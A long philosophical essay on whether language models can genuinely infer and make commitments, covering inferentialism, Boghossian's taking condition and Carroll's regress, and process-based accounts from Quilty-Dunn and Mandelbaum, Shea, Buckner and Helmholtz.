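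Philosophers have long argued over whether thought needs the senses. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) quotes Aristotle's remark that the soul never thinks without an image. Sambrotta cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models, for the proposal that a system could have sapience without sentience. Simonelli has also worked on a theory of meaning that would allow this. *How to be a hyper-inferentialist* (2025) distinguishes strong inferentialism, which includes rules that connect sentences to perception and action, from hyper-inferentialism, which allows only rules that connect sentences to other sentences. Rules of the second kind can apply even to seeing. For example, from "the ball is in front of Ana", "the ball is red" and "the lighting is good", one may infer "Ana sees that the ball is red".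 If rules like this give the whole meaning of "red", a system with no eyes could in principle grasp it, though this doesn't establish whether any existing model has.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models better than its rivals do. Part of their case is that the theory puts the rules of a language before the contents of minds, so it can be applied to a model without first deciding whether the model has intentions. They reject the rival view that a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it would be true, because they think it would make everything a model writes meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. But many critics of language models accept that conclusion, at least about what the words mean to the model, so the argument won't persuade them. Arai and Tsugawa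 acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's philosophy and the way these networks process language, and call for more empirical work. A theory can also fit the sentences a model produces, as it would fit those in a printed encyclopaedia, without making the model a participant.

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", as Sambrotta presents it, takes the opposite view. It grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and even retract claims when prompted, but classes all this as simulated assertion. The models conform to patterns of inference without grasping that some moves are correct and others aren't. Sambrotta agrees, and contrasts children, who are initiated into a practice, with models, which developers calibrate to reproduce statistical regularities. He also rejects a compromise from Williams and Bayne, who think chatbots are part of the way to assertion,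 somewhat like children learning to talk. In his view, the models haven't even partly grasped the norms of inference, because they respond to a different kind of norm, which concerns which words occur together.

Brandom's case against regularism shows that regular behaviour isn't enough for following a rule, but it doesn't show that a system whose behaviour has a statistical explanation can't follow one. A person's speech presumably has a physical explanation too, and nobody concludes from this that she can't follow rules. Inferring that a model can only have learned which words go together from the fact that it learned from word sequences comes close to the redescription fallacy.

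The contrast in training deserves a closer look, because developers do correct their models. In one common method people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the better one a higher score. Arai and Tsugawa give the quantity that its training reduces, averaged over many comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer people preferred, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the reward model reverses the scores, the loss is about 1.31. Developers then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The formula uses only which answer the rater preferred. The rater may have rejected the other because it contradicted itself or because it was rude, and the reward model has to learn the difference from many examples.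 This kind of correction gives less information than "No, that's orange". But small children also often hear "no" without a reason, and the text that models learn from contains many corrections that come with reasons.

Reto Gubelmann made a related point in 2024. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), he holds that the norms of a linguistic community leave traces in the training text, which models can in principle learn. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that people can use a system within a practice without the system taking part in it, and that inferentialism requires an agent that can make commitments and be held responsible for them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) says that people assess a model's outputs as part of their own scorekeeping, but the model keeps no score itself.

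That last claim can be tested, at least in part. If a user contradicts something she wrote twenty messages earlier, a model may point this out and ask which version she stands by. A model that does this has some record of what she has said and what is consistent with it. A defender of the models can also cite Brandom, who accepts that others count as rational if we can map their noises onto our own well enough to converse with them and use their claims as premises. Many people do this with chatbots every day. But Brandom adds that this criterion needs a further account of what makes a practice one of reasoning. A critic can also object that a chatbot is easy to interpret because people wrote the text it learned from.

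Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, ran a small test of this sort on Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. He treated its short answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends as a set of commitments. He then had it use more morally loaded terms and told it to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly acknowledge withdrawing earlier commitments. He concludes that such explanations are tools within our space of reasons and not yet clear cases of taking part in it. A single answer from one model is weak evidence, and people are often bad at acknowledging what they have withdrawn too. His method is still useful because it tests what happens to the rest of a position when one premise is given up.

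Sambrotta's earlier article would still exclude a model that did well on every test like this, because people have to be able to hold a language user responsible, and today's machines can't appreciate punishment or reward. If that is right, sapience needs something like sentience after all. But penalties in this practice don't have to hurt. A colleague who keeps getting colours wrong mainly loses her entitlement, and others start checking the ties themselves. The loss only has to change what she does next, and a system without feelings might meet that condition. It also can't be enough that people treat something as responsible, because then a thermostat could enter the space of reasons if people blamed it for its mistakes.

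### Commitments when the conversation ends

A person who withdraws a claim is not supposed to make it again the next day as if nothing had happened. Suppose an engineer asks a model about a footbridge, and it tells her that the bridge can carry ten tonnes, so a nine-tonne lorry may cross. She shows it that the figure belongs to another bridge, and it takes the claim back. While the conversation lasts, the withdrawal can affect what else the model says. If it has really withdrawn the claim, it should also drop its advice about the lorry without waiting for her to ask.

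Then she closes the window. The model's weights usually stay as they were, and the next user who asks may well hear that the bridge can carry ten tonnes. It therefore matters what we count as the speaker. If the speaker is the whole model, its score is inconsistent, since it may be asserting the figure in one conversation while withdrawing it in another. If each conversation has its own speaker, the score can be consistent, but it ends with the conversation, and nobody can ask that speaker for an explanation afterwards. Some products keep notes between conversations, which could preserve a correction for the same user but not necessarily for anyone else.

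A short life doesn't by itself rule out commitment. Someone who makes a claim and dies a minute later has still made it, and an amnesiac can answer for what he said this morning if a friend reminds him. But the friend can find the amnesiac, who will accept that the words were his. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a transcript pasted into a new conversation. The model might defend or withdraw the old claim, but it would probably treat a different model's transcript in much the same way.

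In practice, a person or an organisation often has to answer for what a machine says. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. A doctor who signs the scan report that a model wrote takes responsibility for its claims. Sambrotta notes that in ordinary chatbot use, it is usually unclear on whose behalf the system could be speaking. The engineer has corrected the figure for herself, but unless the company adopts her correction, the next person to ask about the footbridge will have to find the mistake again.

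## Choosing a standard: taking the premises to support the conclusion

The engineer could also work out, without telling anyone, that the lorry should stay off the footbridge. Other people's scorekeeping has no obvious part in that, so many philosophers try to distinguish inference from association by the thinker's attitude to her own premises. The best-known standard of this kind comes from Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University.

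Boghossian begins *What is inference?* (2012) with an ordinary example. You wake up and remember that it rained last night. You know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that they are wet and choose your shoes accordingly. Drawing that conclusion is something you do, even though it takes almost no effort. Under Boghossian's *taking condition*, as worded in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), someone who infers q from p must be "taking p to support q and drawing q because of that fact".

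To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and believe it for that reason. A bride may know that the forecast supports the conclusion that tomorrow will be sunny, but if she believes it only because she can't bear the thought of rain, she hasn't inferred it from the forecast.

The idea goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who defined inferring as making a judgement because we are aware of other truths that justify it. Boghossian's version allows the premises to be false, or to fail to support the conclusion, as long as the thinker takes them to support it.

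### Why a cause is too little

Everyone in this debate agrees that when you infer, accepting the premises causes you to accept the conclusion. Boghossian argues that this isn't enough for inference, using the example of a depressive. Whenever the man thinks that he is having so much fun, he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought reliably causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

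The philosopher Hilary Kornblith proposes a tighter link, in which mental states affect one another on the basis of their content. The depressive's thoughts have this link too, since the first thought sets him off because it is about fun. Requiring that the premise really support the conclusion would exclude him, but it would also exclude every bad inference. Bechtel's students who affirmed the consequent were inferring, which is why a teacher could mark them down. They would have made no mistake if the same two thoughts had merely come to them one after the other.

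*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) adds a comparison with perception. Someone who wrongly takes a premise to support a conclusion still takes it to support that conclusion, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. By this standard, a language model's fallacies don't show that it can't infer. They might even be useful evidence, because they are cases where a premise is taken to support a conclusion that it doesn't support.

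Boghossian concludes that the depressive doesn't take his first thought to support his second. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, points out that the man could still be making an inference. He might think that his having fun is an anomaly, and conclude from this that the world is full of suffering. This doesn't make causation sufficient for inference, but it means that the same two thoughts in the same order can be an association in one person and an inference in another.

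Boghossian cares about the difference because we hold people responsible for how well they reason. Digestion can also go well or badly, he writes in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), but we don't hold people responsible for how well they digest. He thinks holding people responsible for their reasoning makes sense only if they draw conclusions in light of some view about what supports what.

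He also thinks the condition explains why some inferences seem impossible. An ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, because without the proof she can't see that they support it. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reply that this explains one impossibility by another. Whatever stops her from seeing the support may also stop her from making the inference, in which case the explanation doesn't need the taking condition.

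### The Tortoise's notebook

The main difficulty for the condition is older than the condition itself. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined Achilles trying to get a tortoise to accept a simple argument from geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

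In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts the premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. He says he has yet to grant that Z follows, so Achilles asks him to grant it and writes it down as C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. He now wants D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true, and after that E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

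If taking is a belief that A and B support Z, it looks just like premise C. The thinker then has three premises, and by the taking condition she must take all three to support Z. That belief becomes a fourth premise and the condition applies again, so she never reaches the conclusion.

A defender can reply that the taking is not a premise but stays in the background and guides the step. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the regress comes back anyway. Suppose the taking is general, so that you take any argument of the form "p; if p then q; so q" to be good. To use it on the wet streets, you have to recognise that your thought about the rain has this form and is therefore good, which looks like another inference. Suppose instead that the taking is only about last night's rain and the state of the streets. People can make any number of new inferences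 of the same form, so they can't have a separate taking stored for each. They would have to derive each taking from something general, by inference.

It doesn't help to make the process unconscious. A brain can't finish an infinite series of steps either.

### Intuitions, rules and dispositions

Boghossian has more recently answered that the most basic takings come from *intuitions*. You have a vivid impression that whenever the premises of a modus ponens argument are true, its conclusion must be too. You didn't infer this, so there is no earlier inference to account for. To explain how something so general can guide a particular step, he describes a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. The intention controls each stroke without her having to reason about the ball.

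Wright had already seen that this could remove the reason for requiring thinkers to take their premises to support their conclusions. If a general state can guide a particular step directly, then thinkers make some rational moves without taking them to be good ones, and inference itself might be one of these moves.

Another way out is to say that taking consists in following a rule. Hlobil describes how Boghossian first defended this view in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. To take the rain to support the conclusion about the streets is to apply modus ponens, a rule you accept. But applying a rule seems to need reasoning too. I reason that the rule tells me to do this in certain circumstances, that these are the circumstances, and so I will do it. The shop assistant had the same problem with her colour cards. Boghossian responded by treating rule-following as primitive,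 meaning that nobody can analyse it in other terms. That stops the regress, but it leaves nothing to look for when we want to know whether a pigeon or a network follows a rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hope to do better with rules built into the mind, which makes the question one about the kind of process involved.

John Broome, who commented on Boghossian's original paper, explains taking through dispositions. On his account, someone who believes the premises tends to go on to believe the conclusion, and the step seems right to her and would generally still seem right if she checked it several times. The account requires no extra belief, so there is nothing for Achilles to write down as a further premise. It is also the easiest of the three accounts to test. Its weakness is that "seeming right" is a weak commitment. It seems to Hlobil that there are more whole numbers than even numbers,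 but he accepts the mathematicians' proof that there are equally many, and he isn't irrational for disbelieving what still seems right to him.

*Inference and the taking condition* has yet another proposal, which is that taking is an aspect of believing rather than a separate belief.

### Inferring while calling the inference bad

Hlobil thinks every theory of inference has to explain why it is either impossible or seriously irrational to infer one thing from another while judging that the inference is bad. McHugh and Way give the example of someone who says, "My horoscope promised great things, so I'll pass the test, but horoscopes don't support any such conclusion."

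This conflict is hard to explain because it is between a judgement, "horoscopes are no evidence", and a step in thought, the move from a horoscope to "I'll pass the test". The judgement doesn't contradict the conclusion, and a step doesn't seem to have any content that a judgement could contradict.

Boghossian replies that the step results from taking the horoscope to support the conclusion, and the judgement denies that it does. Hlobil doesn't think Boghossian is entitled to this reply. For a taking to clash with a belief, it must have a content that can be consistent or inconsistent with what the thinker believes. But to escape the regress, Boghossian had to make takings quite unlike beliefs. Treating takings as intuitions doesn't help, because people can disbelieve their intuitions without being irrational. For example, someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion can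 rationally believe they are equal even though they still look unequal.

McHugh and Way's answer seems better, and it doesn't need takings. They compare the horoscope remark with "It's raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is", which is just as odd. Believing something can't always include believing that one has a reason for it, because that second belief would have to include a third, and so on. So a belief can clash with a judgement about reasons even if the believer hadn't thought about reasons before. An inference could clash with such a judgement in the same way.

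They accept that someone who infers *treats* the premises as supporting the conclusion, which is weaker than taking them to support it. A man who walks across a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough, whether or not he has thought about its thickness. If the ice is thin, he has made a mistake. Similarly, an inference can commit a thinker to the premises supporting the conclusion, even if she has no state that represents this.

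### The kind clerk and the salty pizza

Boghossian says that a reasoner is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. Siegel's cases are meant to challenge this. In one, you are queuing at the post office, listening to a clerk explain the cost of sending a package, and it strikes you that she is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the packages, but you couldn't say so if asked. In another, you usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you stop after one and decide that it is yucky. You don't realize that you are responding to how salty the pepperoni tastes, how greasy it looks, its reminding you of someone you dislike who loves it, and the force you have begun to feel in arguments against eating meat.

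Siegel counts both as inferences because each conclusion is only as good as the reasons for it. Saltiness may be a decent reason to leave the pizza, but an enemy's fondness for it is a poor one.

A defender of the taking condition might say that you take *some features or other* of the clerk to support your conclusion. But her tone of voice and the other particular features led you to that conclusion, and your vague thought that there must have been something comes from your response to them. The defender might instead say that you do take those particular features to support it, in a state you can't access. Siegel then asks what this state adds to the fact that you responded to the features. She holds that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information and doesn't require a separate state of endorsing the response, though she doesn't offer a full analysis of it.

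Boghossian has answered a similar case from the philosopher Mark Richard, who keeps meeting two acquaintances at conferences and one day simply realises that they are sleeping together. Boghossian thinks this is an intuition, which past experience caused but Richard didn't infer from premises unknown to him. The same could be true of the kind clerk. This answer fits the pizza case less well, because Siegel adds that your conclusion would weaken if the grease turned out to be glare from the lights, and that is a response to a defeater. If intuitions respond to defeaters too, they differ from inferences mainly in whether the thinker can name her premises, and that ability seems a weak basis for the distinction.

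### Plovers, children and unseen premises

Kornblith contrasts the frog with the piping plover. A frog will suck up one pellet of birdshot after another as they roll past. A nesting plover feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. Kornblith calls it reasoning when the plover learns that a particular animal is harmless and stops feigning injury for that animal.

Boghossian disagrees because he thinks a thinker who infers must have been able to do otherwise, and he finds it hard to see how animals could meet that condition. Yet he includes small children, such as Jack, who is playing hide-and-seek, sees Jill's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she must be behind a different one. Some might object that Jack is too young to think about support. Boghossian replies that children probably grasp "follows from" at around three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from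 reality, though he says this is a conjecture and that he doesn't know the research. He therefore excludes the plover because of his views on control, not because of evidence about whether the bird takes premises to support conclusions.

Wright would drop the condition that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. In his view, inferring is just accepting a conclusion for the reason that you accept certain premises. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen for those reasons, without also having to think that they are good ones. A child or a smart dog can act for reasons in this way too. Wright admits that he can't say what makes something the reason a thinker acted on. His view also has trouble explaining habitual fallacies. He thinks basic rules of logic apply to us because a creature that constantly broke them wouldn't count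 as having the beliefs in question, but people do keep making certain invalid inferences.

Boghossian holds that in quick, unreflective reasoning, we take the premises to support the conclusion *tacitly*. Someone with a new phone first follows the rule for unlocking it step by step. Later she unlocks it while thinking about something else, and tries to recall the rule only if the phone stays locked. He thinks that takings can guide us in the same way, without feeling like anything.

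This covers the wet streets, but other cases are harder. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. People saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. This made q easier to process. Showing q in the same way did not make p easier to process, although a plain association between the two might have worked in both directions. Boghossian could class this with visual processing, which he doesn't count as the person's own reasoning. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, finds nothing incoherent in the condition, but argues that it can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we have gained by inference.

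### Looking for taking in a network

Boghossian treats the word "so" as a sign that a person takes her premises to support her conclusion. It is a poor sign in a language model, which would have learned from text where to put "so". McHugh and Way doubt that the word shows much even in people, since it may only mark that someone is making an inference.

Hlobil's phenomenon suggests a better test. An experimenter could pick a fallacy that a model often commits, such as affirming the consequent, and get the model to judge that steps of this form are bad. She would then give it problems on other subjects that invite the same step. If the model still made the step, its judgments about inferences would seem to have little influence on how it draws conclusions. If it stopped, that would be some evidence that it treats premises as supporting conclusions, though it wouldn't establish that anything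 in the model represents the support. The test is also hard to pass, since even a student can state that a form is invalid and then use it in the next exercise.

Broome's account requires little more than such behaviour. If taking is a state that helps guide the inference, an experimenter would need to find an internal state that is present when the network draws a conclusion from premises, whatever the subject, and absent when one statement merely prompts another, as in the depressive's case. The state should also be present when the network accepts a bad argument, or it might only be tracking validity. She would then have to change that state without changing the network's representation of the premises. If the network no longer drew the conclusion, she would have evidence that it had been drawing it because of that state, as the condition requires, though Wright warns that a state can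 cause a step without guiding it in the right way.

This standard doesn't require a belief that the premises support the conclusion, and Boghossian says that takings are not beliefs. The premises needn't be beliefs either. Wright points out that people reason from suppositions, as a detective does when she supposes that the butler did it to see what would follow. She accepts the premise only temporarily, and a model working through a user's invented premises may have some state that plays the same role as her acceptance.

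It is less clear whether the taking must be conscious. Boghossian calls tacit takings conscious, but he also says they have no particular feel, and his wording of the condition doesn't mention consciousness. He excludes machines for a different reason: we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though perhaps we hold responsible the people who design, build or use them. A network could therefore meet the taking condition as worded, by having a state that registers support and controls what it concludes, and Boghossian would still not call the result inference.

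## Choosing a standard: the kind of process that links the states

Boghossian excludes machines because of how people treat reasoners, but that doesn't help a psychologist who wants to know what happens between one thought and the next. Several philosophers instead define inference by the process that links the thoughts. On their accounts, a thinker can infer something without noticing, whether or not anyone holds her responsible. They disagree about which processes qualify. The strictest account requires logical rules that apply to sentence-like thoughts, while under the most inclusive, much of ordinary vision could count as inference.

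### Rules built into the mind

Suppose you are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously notice your front door open and shut, but a moment later you find that you believe your flatmate is home. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version of this example, she is usually at her partner's place, the person at the door is more often your nosy landlord, and you know that he is abroad. Habit, formed from past pairings, should have made you think of the landlord. It seems more likely that you worked out who it was from what you knew, without being aware of it.

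They call this kind of step a *bare inferential transition*. A transition from state A to state B is one if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are *discursive representations*, which means that they are built, like sentences, from parts that have their own meaning and role.
2. The system has a rule built into its architecture, and A and B fit the two halves of the rule because of their structure. Apart from logical words such as "if" and "not", it makes no difference what the parts are about.
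3. No intervening factor is responsible for the transition.

The correct way to divide the sentence "Bananas are often yellow" is into "bananas", "are" and "often yellow". Pieces such as "bana" and "nas a" mean nothing. But you can cut a photograph of a banana anywhere, and each piece still shows part of the scene. The photograph therefore has parts but lacks the kind of structure that a logical rule could use.

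A rule of the kind they have in mind might lead from any thought of the form "X is an [adjective] [noun]" to "X is a [noun]". A thinker following it would go from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" without using any knowledge of cows. She would also go from "Daisy is an imaginary cow" to "Daisy is a cow". That faulty inference needn't be a problem for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who leave open whether the mind's own logic is good.

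The condition about intervening factors excludes cases where a sequence of thoughts matches an inference only by luck. For example, someone may think "p" and "if p then q" and then think "q" only because of an old association.

By "built in", Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mean more than a tendency. A rule is built into a system if, whenever the system has a representation that fits the first half of the rule, it produces one that fits the second half, other things being equal. Only something below the level of thought, such as a memory limit or a brain injury, can prevent this, so a belief or a desire can't. If modus ponens is built into you, wanting the streets to be dry won't stop you from concluding that they are wet once you have both premises in mind, though it might keep you from thinking about the rain.

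A system's dispositions are what it usually does, and they don't always match its rules. People with some kinds of aphasia still know English but can't produce a sentence. Similarly, a mind could have modus ponens built in but seldom complete the step because something keeps interfering. Conversely, the person who eats a banana every morning is disposed to go from "banana" to "something yellow", but no logical rule produces the second thought.

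Nothing in the mind has to represent the rule, so the regress in Carroll's Tortoise story, where each rule must be added as another premise, doesn't start. The thinker doesn't have to approve of the rule either. A logician who has come to reject modus ponens may still go from "the apple is red" and "if it is red, it is coloured" to "it is coloured", and then reject the step. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count this as a bare inference. If she were also disposed to think "it is red, *therefore* it is coloured", they would call the inference *rich*, which is their version of the taking condition.

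A theorist can defend almost any proposed rule by blaming its failures on interference. To be convincing, she needs separate evidence of what interfered. For example, if memory load causes the mistakes, people should make more of them while they are trying to remember a phone number.

### The unseen 3

In Reverberi and colleagues' experiment with hidden premises, one of the conditionals was "If there's a 3 then there's an 8". An unseen 3 made the 8 easier to process, but an unseen 8 didn't make the 3 easier to process. People had read both numbers in the conditional, so having seen them recently can't explain why the effect went in only one direction. Knowledge of the world can't explain it either, since 3s don't generally come with 8s.

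Association also seems a poor explanation, but that judgment depends heavily on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's assumption that associations work equally well in both directions. People read the 3 before the 8, and if a new association can run mainly in reading order, it would produce the same result. Wording the conditional as "There's an 8 if there's a 3" would help separate the two explanations. The result also concerns only how easily people processed a number, which doesn't establish that they believed the number was there.

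Other experiments strengthen the case for automatic logic. Handley and colleagues gave people modus ponens arguments and asked them to judge either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Participants judged whether it followed more quickly and accurately than whether it was believable. When the two answers conflicted, as when a valid argument led to the conclusion that a feather is heavy, participants were slower to judge believability, but their judgements of logic were hardly affected. This is hard to explain if people start with what they believe and work out the logic later.

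Hazing provides a third line of evidence. People who suffer to get into a group, such as through a degrading fraternity initiation, tend to like it more. Association should make them like it less, because they now connect the group with unpleasant feelings. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the effect as an unconscious argument: if I had gone through that for a poor group, I would be stupid; I am not stupid; so the group is not poor. They cite an earlier finding that the effect disappears in people with a low opinion of themselves, which is what should happen if "I am not stupid" is a premise and these people lack it.

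### Red apples and mental pictures

A person who knows that an apple is red can infer that it is coloured, but the structure of these two thoughts doesn't explain the inference. They have the forms "X is Y" and "X is Z", and a rule that allowed her to move from the first form to the second would also let her conclude that the apple is square.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that steps such as the one from "red" to "coloured" are of two kinds. Sometimes the thinker also has the thought "if something is red, then it is coloured" and reaches the conclusion by modus ponens. Otherwise "red" merely triggers "coloured" by association, and extinction, in which one repeatedly occurs without the other, should be able to weaken the link. This prediction is clear but hard to test, because nobody can show a person red things that have no colour. An experimenter would have to separate the words or the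 thoughts instead.

This reply conflicts with Sellars, who denied that a step from "west" to "east" needs an unspoken conditional. It also has an odd consequence for experts. A new doctor may reason from a rule about shadows on chest scans, while an experienced one who has read thousands of scans goes straight from the shadow to the diagnosis. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that repeated inferences can turn into associations that still feel like inferences. Yet if someone tells the experienced doctor that the scanner is faulty, she will drop the diagnosis at once, without extinction. They could say this shows that she still holds the conditional, but then it is hard to see what behaviour would show that a thinker had reasoned without one.

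Mental pictures raise a similar problem. Suppose one visual representation records that something is red, another that something is square, and the visual system combines them into a picture of a red square. This looks like the logical step from "p" and "q" to "p and q". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Non-Inferential Transitions*, deny that it is, because the same part of the picture represents both the redness and the squareness, so a rule couldn't pick out either one separately. They cite mental rotation experiments as evidence that pictures bind features in this way. People take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object the further apart the drawings' orientations are, as if they couldn't read off the shape without the orientation. A rule for combining such pictures has to mention colours and shapes, so it isn't a rule of logic.

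Their standard therefore excludes any creature that thinks only in pictures, however well it thinks. It also needs an addition to cover conclusions that are only probable, such as the one about the weather and the pond. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that the mind's language may contain symbols for probability, and they accept that their account depends on some theory of this sort succeeding.

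### What a basic deep network lacks

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, focuses more on how a system processes its representations than on how they are built. A step is *content-specific* if it tends to preserve truth only because of what its particular input and output are about. For example, a trained network may go from certain patterns of dots to the label "train". This works because those patterns usually come from pictures of trains, but it doesn't help determine which patterns should get the label "cherry". In contrast, anyone who infers "Abe flies" from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" can reason the same way about meerkats or Socrates, so that step isn't content-specific. Shea proposes this distinction as a good way to understand the difference between an association and a rule.

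In his view, a basic deep network, one with several hidden layers and nothing added, is mostly a large collection of content-specific steps. Because the steps have so little in common, training the network on something new can ruin what it has already learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Such a network also has no store of past events to look up. Experience only changes its weights, and therefore how it responds.

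Shea illustrates the problem with an animal that should turn left at a lone pine today because it saw nearly ripe fruit somewhere else days ago. If it could have seen any of ten things on each of the last six days, there are 10⁶, or a million, possible histories, and a system that relied only on trained responses would have to be ready for every one. An animal that could store "the fruit is nearly ripe" and use it at the pine would need only that one memory. Shea takes the argument from Charles Gallistel and Adam King but thinks they underrated trained responses. He cites GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights.

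The missing ability, according to Shea, is to apply one procedure to many different contents, and the most useful addition is a store of explicit memories for the procedure to work on. Some game-playing programs have both. When such a program meets a screen it has never seen, it looks up similar screens and averages the rewards that followed each move, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Say it moved left on a screen with a similarity of 0.8 to the new one and later got a reward of 10, and moved left on a screen with a similarity of 0.2 and got nothing. Then the estimate for moving left is

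0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If the estimate for moving right is 5, the program moves left. It does the same sum whatever is on the screen. Engineers can write such procedures by hand, or a network can learn them in training.

Shea's claim concerns the activity patterns across a whole layer, because these are what represent trains and cherries. What the network does with one pattern may have little in common with what it does with another, even though, as Shea accepts, each unit multiplies, adds and adjusts in the same way whatever the picture shows. This is a good reply to the objection that every network already works in a uniform way, and it means that the arithmetic of single units can't settle the matter.

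Shea's distinction also doesn't match the standard that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set. The game-playing program's memory of a screen can be a plain list of numbers with no sentence-like structure, so its general procedure would fail their first condition. Conversely, a thinker may go directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" without thinking that dogs bark. This step connects two structured thoughts, and Shea describes it as an inference, but it is content-specific. His distinction is therefore better at separating two kinds of inference than at separating inference from other processes. It becomes a strict standard only if we add that content-specific steps don't count as inference.

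### When is a giraffe safe to attack?

Cameron Buckner, who wrote with Millière about the redescription fallacy, thinks much less is enough for inference. In an abstract on PhilPeople, he opposes what he calls Classical Inferentialism, the view that creatures without language can't make rational inferences. His own model covers *practical* inferences, which are about what to do. On this model, an animal can make one by judging how similar its situation is to situations of a certain kind, and the judgement is good if it compares the features that matter in the animal's environment.

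Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a skull. *Do animals think rationally?* (Kever, 2017), an account of Buckner's work, reports that lions in Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe in a sandy river bed may get stuck or trip. On Buckner's model, a lioness who sees a giraffe step onto the sand can attack because the scene is similar enough to a hunt worth trying, without thinking "if the ground is soft, then giraffes can't kick well".

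The natural objection is that this is just discrimination. Kant would have said that different representations drive the lioness to different actions, as they do the dog with its roast. The same objection can be made to another of Buckner's examples. Elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park can tell people apart by ethnicity, sex and age, and treat Maasai men as a threat but not Kamba men, women or children. Kever says this suggests they understand that Maasai men sometimes kill elephants. The behavior shows that the elephants discriminate well, but it could also come from a fear that each elephant learned from experience or from its mother.

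Buckner answers that some animals not only respond to the similarity but also have an internal signal of how confident they are, which they can use to choose among their options. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, describes an experiment that illustrates what such a signal could do. Subjects learned to pick one symbol when a pattern on a screen was dense and another when it was sparse. A right answer earned a reward, and a wrong one meant a wait with no chance of further rewards. The experimenters then added a third symbol, which let the subject skip to the next pattern without a penalty. Both people and animals used it mainly for the borderline patterns. Melis explains this by a feeling of uncertainty, which doesn't require thinking about one's own thoughts.

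A sceptic can treat the third symbol as the learned response to medium patterns, so that the animal is now sorting into three groups instead of two. A feeling of uncertainty would be the better explanation if the animals also used the symbol sensibly from the first trial of a new task. Even then, the result would show only that an animal can regulate its choices, not that it responds to what makes a giraffe vulnerable. The story about the lions doesn't include a test of confidence. It would be stronger evidence if a lioness who had hunted giraffes only on sand also attacked when she first saw one on ice or deep mud.

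### Helmholtz and the continuum

The most inclusive account of inference starts with vision. A small ball nearby and a large ball further away can cast images of the same size on the eye, yet people usually see how big each ball is. Helmholtz thought the mind reaches such results much as a reasoner reaches a conclusion. He proposed that we "speak of the psychic acts of ordinary perception as unconscious conclusions", though he still distinguished them somewhat from conscious ones.

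In *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, Laukaityte and Colombo build on this by defining inference as a rationally evaluable transition from input and current representations to an output representation, in the context of information that matters to the organism. A transition is "rationally evaluable" if we can judge it as better or worse. They judge it by how well it serves the organism in its surroundings, including how fast it is and how few resources it uses. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, language or rules of logic, so it can apply to a person's visual system as well as to the person, and to other organisms. Laukaityte and Colombo say it could also apply to certain artificial systems.

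Critics complain that this erases the difference between inference and association. Laukaityte and Colombo reply that there was never a sharp line. They think transitions plausibly form a continuum, from merely causal ones to a person's conscious inferences in language. Where a transition lies on it depends on factors such as the kind of system, the information the system draws on and how it uses the result.

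A gradual change can still have clear cases at both ends, so the continuum isn't a reason to stop distinguishing inference from association. But we still need to know what increases along the continuum, and we can't tell from "the kind of system" what to measure. Paul Bello, commenting on their post, also doubts that everything varies by degree. People can deliberately hold on to a premise and apply a rule to it, and he thinks this looks more like a capacity that a system has or lacks.

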